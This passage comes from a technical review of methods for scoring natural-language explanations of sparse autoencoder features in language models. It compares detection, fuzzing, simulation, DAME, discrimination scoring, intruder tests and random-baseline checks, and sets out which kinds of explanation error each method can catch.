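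The rank correlation between the interpretability and steering scores (Kendall's tau) was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we ignore ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54. Among those with about 520 or 820 active features per token, it was slightly negative but could not be distinguished from zero.

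Wang and colleagues then chose features by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability fell to about zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the features that steer well. But in their overview of the method, they describe the second comparison as interpretability against the gain from selection. If so, a correlation of zero would mean that selection helps all SAEs about equally, and the original weak link between interpretability and steering could still hold.

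Both comparisons use one average per SAE. They can help someone choose an SAE, but they don't show whether a well-explained feature steers better than a badly explained one in the same SAE.

Explanations that cover both what activates a feature and how it affects the output may be more useful for steering. *From Input to Output* also describes a trial with 500 pairs of a concept and a feature, in which a language model used the agent's descriptions and test scores to predict which features would steer well. As the filter based on these predictions became stricter, the steering scores of the remaining pairs were on average 23% higher than without a filter. An earlier filter based only on output scores did slightly worse than no filter. Because the model saw test scores as well as descriptions, the gain may not come from the wording alone.

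### What an explanation has to claim

Evidence can count against an explanation only if it conflicts with something the explanation implies. "Mentions of coffee", written from activating excerpts, is a claim about when a feature fires. It would be wrong if the feature stayed off on most mentions of coffee or fired just as strongly on tea. A low SFAL or a failed attempt at steering can't refute it, because it implies nothing about which other features fire in the same passage or which words become more likely.

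More ambitious explanations are open to more kinds of evidence:

| Claim about a coffee feature | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It fires on mentions of coffee | Many mentions on which it stays off, or strong firing on other text |
| It tends to fire in the same passages as the "drink" feature | Joint firing no higher than chance, counted by passage |
| It makes "beans" more likely after "coffee" | No fall in the score for "beans" when someone removes it there |
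| Its effect on the output is the same everywhere | Removal changes the scores in different directions in different contexts |
| It does the same work as another coffee feature | Removing each one changes different scores on the tokens they share |

A claim that a feature helps perform an operation needs a test of that operation. For the explanation "helps copy the word that came next last time", diffuse changes in the output don't count as evidence against it, because the word to copy changes from prompt to prompt. The explanation would be in doubt if removing the feature didn't lower the score of the word to be copied in each prompt.

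Finding no effect is weaker evidence against a claimed effect than finding a different one. If removing one coffee feature leaves "beans" as likely as before, another feature may have compensated, so the researcher should remove both before rejecting the claim that the first feature promotes "beans". Features that fire on the same tokens are the first candidates to check, although firing together can't establish that they have the same effect.

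## Which checks catch which errors in an explanation

A claim about when a feature fires can be wrong in several ways, and a check that exposes one kind of error may miss another. Suppose a feature fires on mentions of coffee, most strongly on espresso. Each of these explanations would contain a different error:

- "Food and drink" is too broad.
- "Espresso" is too narrow.
- "Tea" names the wrong concept.
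- "Coffee, especially instant coffee" names the right concept but gets the strength wrong.
- "Coffee" misses a second meaning if the feature also fires on the programming language Java.

The scorer's individual mistakes often distinguish these errors, but an average score doesn't. If the explanation is too broad, the scorer predicts that the feature will fire on texts where it doesn't, and if the explanation is too narrow, the scorer misses texts where the feature fires. The scorer also misses texts when the explanation omits a second meaning, but those texts share a subject that the explanation never mentions. An explanation that is wrong only about how strongly the feature fires may cause no mistakes in a yes/no test of whether it fires.

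### How far the scores agree

In 2024, Paulo and colleagues computed several scores for the same 800 explanations. The scores were positively correlated, but some often disagreed. Fuzzing agreed most closely with simulation, since both mostly test whether an explanation picks out the right tokens. Simulation had a much lower correlation with detection and embedding scoring, which test explanations against whole excerpts.

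They also tried surprisal scoring, which measures whether an explanation makes activating text easier for a language model to predict. It agreed least with the other scores, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.34, about half that of fuzzing.

Some disagreement is useful, because the scores catch different mistakes, but they can also disagree because they are noisy.

### How much of a score is noise

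Van der Ben and colleagues measured this noise on about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that features keep their scores exactly, and values below 0.5 count as poor. The table gives results for three of their four scores, with Pythia first:

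| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Explainer model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The low values for the random draw are the most worrying, because the draw should not matter. For simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This instability was not visible in the average scores. On Pythia, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections, while the scores of individual features rose and fell.

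Low values for the text collection are less concerning, since a feature may be specific to one kind of text. But that may not explain all of them, because van der Ben and colleagues found the same instability between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections.

These choices also mattered more than the SAE's design. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin likewise finds that the measures in SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, vary more between random seeds than researchers had assumed.

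Averaging over several draws helps, but it can take many. By the standard formula for repeated measurements, raising detection's reliability from 0.18 to 0.75 on Pythia would take about 14 draws, and reaching 0.75 on Apertus would take about 40. For simulation, the correlation between draws is not above zero, so the formula gives no number of draws that would be enough.

The results for fuzzing are hard to reconcile with its correlation of 0.69 with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study. A score can correlate that strongly with another measure only if its own reliability is at least 0.69², or about 0.48, but the highest value for fuzzing in the table is 0.35. Part of the gap may come from what counts as noise, since people rated one fixed explanation per feature, while van der Ben and colleagues also varied the explanations. The two versions of fuzzing may also differ in how noisy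 they are, so a good result for one doesn't carry over to the other.

Someone choosing between two explanations of the same feature should score both on the same examples. Simulation and detection scores were stable when only the wording changed, so most of the noise in them should cancel out when the examples are the same. Comparing the explanations with each other can't replace scoring them, because van der Ben and colleagues found that explanations stayed similar even when their scores changed a lot.

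### Why random negatives let broad explanations pass

Detection needs negative examples, meaning texts on which the feature does not fire. Researchers often pick them at random, which makes the test too easy for a broad explanation to pass.

In the invented corpus used earlier, 150 of 10,000 passages activate the coffee feature, and all of them are among the 500 passages about food and drink. Suppose a scorer tests the explanation "food and drink" on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 random ones that don't. It will correctly predict activation for the first 100. Only 350 of the 9,850 passages that don't activate the feature are about food and drink, so it will wrongly predict activation for about four of the other 100. Its accuracy is about 98%, although 70% of the food and drink passages don't activate the feature.

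Now suppose the 100 negatives come from passages where the "drink" feature fires and the coffee feature doesn't. They are all about food and drink, so the scorer predicts that the coffee feature fires on every one, and its accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing. The explanation "coffee" would still score 100%.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They report that negative examples expose wrong explanations more effectively when taken from sentences similar to the activating ones. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, construct their test cases. They insert tokens into text to see whether the tokens alone activate a feature, and have a language model write counterexamples to the concept that the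 feature supposedly represents.

Broad explanations cause problems when they are used to predict activations. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) used a language model to predict activations from explanations, then replaced the real values in the model being explained with these predictions. The features came from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what one part of a layer computes. Replacing even 20% of the features damaged the model's performance. Adjusting the predictions to match the usual distribution of activations helped, but the result was still no better than setting the output of that whole part to zero. The paper attributes this to explanations that are not specific enough, which lead to predictions of activity where there is none. It suggests showing the explainer pairs of very similar features to bring out the differences.

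The choice of positive examples matters in the same way for explanations that are too narrow. "Espresso" does well on the coffee feature's strongest activations but fails on the weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues drew ten activating examples from each tenth of the activation range, so their test could catch this error. Van der Ben and colleagues' version of detection compares the strongest activating texts with random ones, so explanations that are too broad or too narrow can still score well.

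### Negatives from a feature's neighbours

An explanation can be accurate and still fit many other features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with another feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features.

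Much of this overlap is harmless. The "plural nouns" features come from 18 layers of two models, and several layers can each have one without any error. The ten features labelled "she" are a clearer problem because they all come from the same place in one model.

McCann sorts earlier critiques of explanation scores into three groups. Some found that random baselines score about as well as real SAEs, others that the tests penalize broad explanations too little, and others that being able to predict when a feature fires isn't enough to predict what happens when someone changes it. He adds that detection can't reveal when an explanation fits several features. His proof assumes that two features have the same explanation and fire on exactly the same test texts, so they must get the same score. But no description of when such features fire could separate them on those texts either. The practical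 problem is that a test may leave out the texts on which the two features differ.

His remedy, discrimination scoring, includes those texts in the test. For each feature, it finds the neighbours whose firing is most similar by Jaccard similarity. It then samples pairs of texts, one where only the feature fires and one where only a neighbour does, and checks whether the scorer rates the explanation as a better fit for the first. The explanation "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, or chance, against another plural-noun feature.

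McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this takes 32 times as much computation as a detection score. McCann seems to count a detection score as a single judgment. This design requires 64 judgments, fewer than the 200 examples per feature that Paulo and colleagues used to compare explanation methods.

He also proposes a simpler correction that divides a detection score by the number of features with the same explanation. This is easy to evade, since "nouns in the plural" would count as a different explanation from "plural nouns".

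McCann has not tested discrimination scoring, so drawing negatives from functional neighbours remains a suggestion. It should work well for the coffee feature, where an explanation such as "coffee, and people drinking things" would fail on passages where people drink water. But if tea and coffee seldom appear in the same passage, the tea feature may not be among the functional neighbours, and the test would then miss that "hot drinks" is too broad. Taking some negatives from texts that activate the feature's closest neighbours in meaning would catch such errors. A few random texts would still help catch explanations unrelated to the feature.

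### Right concept, wrong strength

Yes/no tests treat all activations alike, so they can't reliably distinguish the explanation "coffee, especially espresso" from "coffee, especially instant coffee". The scorer can instead predict activation strength on a scale from zero to the feature's maximum, divided into perhaps ten steps. Zhang and Wang point out that one extreme value can ruin such a scale. If a feature reaches 100 once and otherwise stays below 10, nearly all its activations fall in the lowest step.

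Their own scorer, DAME, uses ranking instead. It divides texts into low, medium and high groups by the feature's activations. Each question shows one text from each group, and a language model must order them using only the explanation. The score is the share of questions with all three in the right order, so guessing would give about 17%.

Zhang and Wang tested scoring methods on 80 synthetic features with known rules for which texts should produce high, medium or zero activation. For each feature, they wrote one correct explanation and one that swapped high and medium. DAME scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 features. The method that predicts activation strength in steps did so for 67, and no yes/no method did so for more than 22.

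Some of the yes/no methods did worse than a score that ignores strength would. Such a score would be unaffected by the swap, so the correct explanation should win close to 50% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. It won 58% under detection, but only 31% under a second yes/no score and 24% under a version of fuzzing, so something else in the setup must have favoured the reversed explanations.

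The test isolates the one error that DAME was designed to catch, so it doesn't establish that DAME is better at catching other errors. On real features, DAME's scores also depend heavily on which language models write and judge the explanations. In six SAEs, the features that account for most of the activation scored 3 to 19 percentage points lower than the rest, depending on the models used.

### Missed second meanings

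A rare second meaning is easy to overlook. Suppose 10% of the coffee feature's activations are on the programming language Java. In a detection test with 100 activating and 100 other texts, the explanation "coffee" will miss about ten texts and still score about 95%. If the feature fires only weakly on Java and the test uses only the strongest activations, the test will contain no Java texts, and the missing meaning won't lower the score at all.

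Zhang and Wang describe a more extreme case, a feature that fires on only 0.01% of tokens, in mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so the scorer correctly answers no every time, and an explanation that mentions only Socrates gets a perfect score. They raise this as an objection to yes/no scoring in general, but it doesn't apply to the tests Paulo and colleagues ran, which always included activating examples.

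The simplest check is to read the activating texts that the scorer got wrong and see whether they have something in common. The explainer can also look for more than one meaning from the start. SAGE, an automated explainer by Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), writes several explanations for each feature, designs an experiment to test each one and revises them based on the results. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi use explanations with separate components, so a second meaning can have its own component.

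### Scoring without an explanation

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tests whether a feature has a clear meaning at all by asking a person or a language model to find the intruder among five short texts. Four of the texts activate the feature to a similar degree, while the intruder activates other features but not this one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

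On 56 features from SmolLM2, a small open model, human accuracy averaged 65%, and a third of the features scored above 80%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human results, though the humans were the researchers. If a feature scores high on this test but its explanation has a low detection score, the problem is probably the explanation. If both scores are low, rewriting the explanation may not help.

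The test can also suggest that a feature has a second meaning. If it fires equally often on coffee and Java, half of the trials will have three texts about one and one about the other. Those trials will have two odd ones out, so accuracy should fall.

In a variation, all five texts activated the feature, but the intruder activated it more or less strongly than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B found a weakly activating text among the strongest ones 51% of the time. Strong and weak activations therefore often occur in visibly different texts, and an explanation that doesn't mention strength can leave out a real difference.

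### Comparing relevance with activation

Researchers can also write their own test texts and look at the activations. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents a visual tool for this. A user enters a concept, and the tool finds features in Gemma-2-2b whose explanations are close to it in meaning. The user then types text and sees how strongly each token activates a chosen feature.

For each text, there are four possible combinations of relevance to the explanation and activation:

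| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Text fits the explanation** | Supports the explanation | Explanation may be too broad or wrong |
| **Text doesn't fit the explanation** | Explanation may be too narrow, wrong or missing a meaning | Supports the explanation, if the text is close to fitting |

The lower left cell is the hardest to fill, because the user has to think of a text that activates the feature for a reason the explanation doesn't give. Searching the explanations for coffee also won't find a coffee feature mislabelled "Italian surnames". ConceptViz partly makes up for this by suggesting features with similar activation patterns when the expected feature doesn't activate.

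Some features, like the drinks feature in Llama 3.1 8B, fire mainly in certain contexts, so a feature's failure to fire on a few texts that mention a concept isn't enough to reject an explanation. The tester should try each concept in several contexts.

### High scores for partly random features

A high score may not mean much if features that learned little can also get one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines that restricted what the SAE could learn. One froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, another froze the encoder directions, and a third let the decoder directions move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. On Gemma-2-2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. This comparison is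 based on a single run.

The baselines are only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still learns when each feature fires, which is what an explanation describes. With a frozen encoder, each feature has a random direction but a learned threshold. The model tends to represent similar texts with similar activations, so the texts that exceed the threshold may still have something in common. In the third version, a direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with another direction at right angles to that starting point. This is far higher than chance would produce, so the direction can still learn a lot.

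A high score is therefore evidence that an explanation predicts when a feature fires, but not that the model uses the feature as a unit. The explanation can be correct even if the feature is arbitrary. Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the known features and the fourth recovered 43%.

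McCann cites Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on models with random weights scored about as well as those trained on real models. Intervention scores may discriminate better, since Paulo and colleagues found that these scores clearly separated a trained SAE from a randomly initialised one.

Two baselines would make explanation scores easier to interpret. Shuffling the explanations, as suggested earlier for SFAL, would show how much of the score depends on them, and scoring a partly frozen SAE would show how much depends on full training.

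### Checks and errors

Zhang and Wang directly tested how well DAME and yes/no scores detect errors of strength. The other entries in this table mostly follow from how each check works, and all of them assume enough examples to keep noise low. "By share" means the score falls in proportion to the share of test examples that involve the second meaning.

| Check | Too broad | Too narrow | Wrong concept | Wrong strength | Missed second meaning |
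|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, random negatives | Rarely | Yes, if weak activations are included | Yes | No | By share |
| Detection, close negatives | Yes | Yes, if weak activations are included | Yes | No | By share |
| Fuzzing | Rarely | Yes, if weak activations are included | Yes | No | By share |
| Simulation | Partly, but seldom run on silent texts | Yes, if weak activations are included | Yes | Partly | By share |
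| Embedding scoring | Rarely | Weakly | If the topic differs | No | Weakly |
| DAME | If the low group includes close texts | Yes | Yes | Yes | By share |
| Discrimination scoring (untested) | Yes, if a neighbour fires on the extra cases | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Relevance against activation | Yes, with well-chosen texts | Yes, with well-chosen texts | Yes | Yes, by inspection | Only if the tester tries it |
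| Intruder detection | No | No | No | No | Gives a hint, without testing the explanation |
| SFAL | Rarely | Rarely | If the subject differs | No | Rarely |
| Output-based tests | No | No | Only for claims about effects | Only for claims about effects | Only for effects |
| Partly random SAEs | No | No | No | No | No, but they show what a high score is worth |
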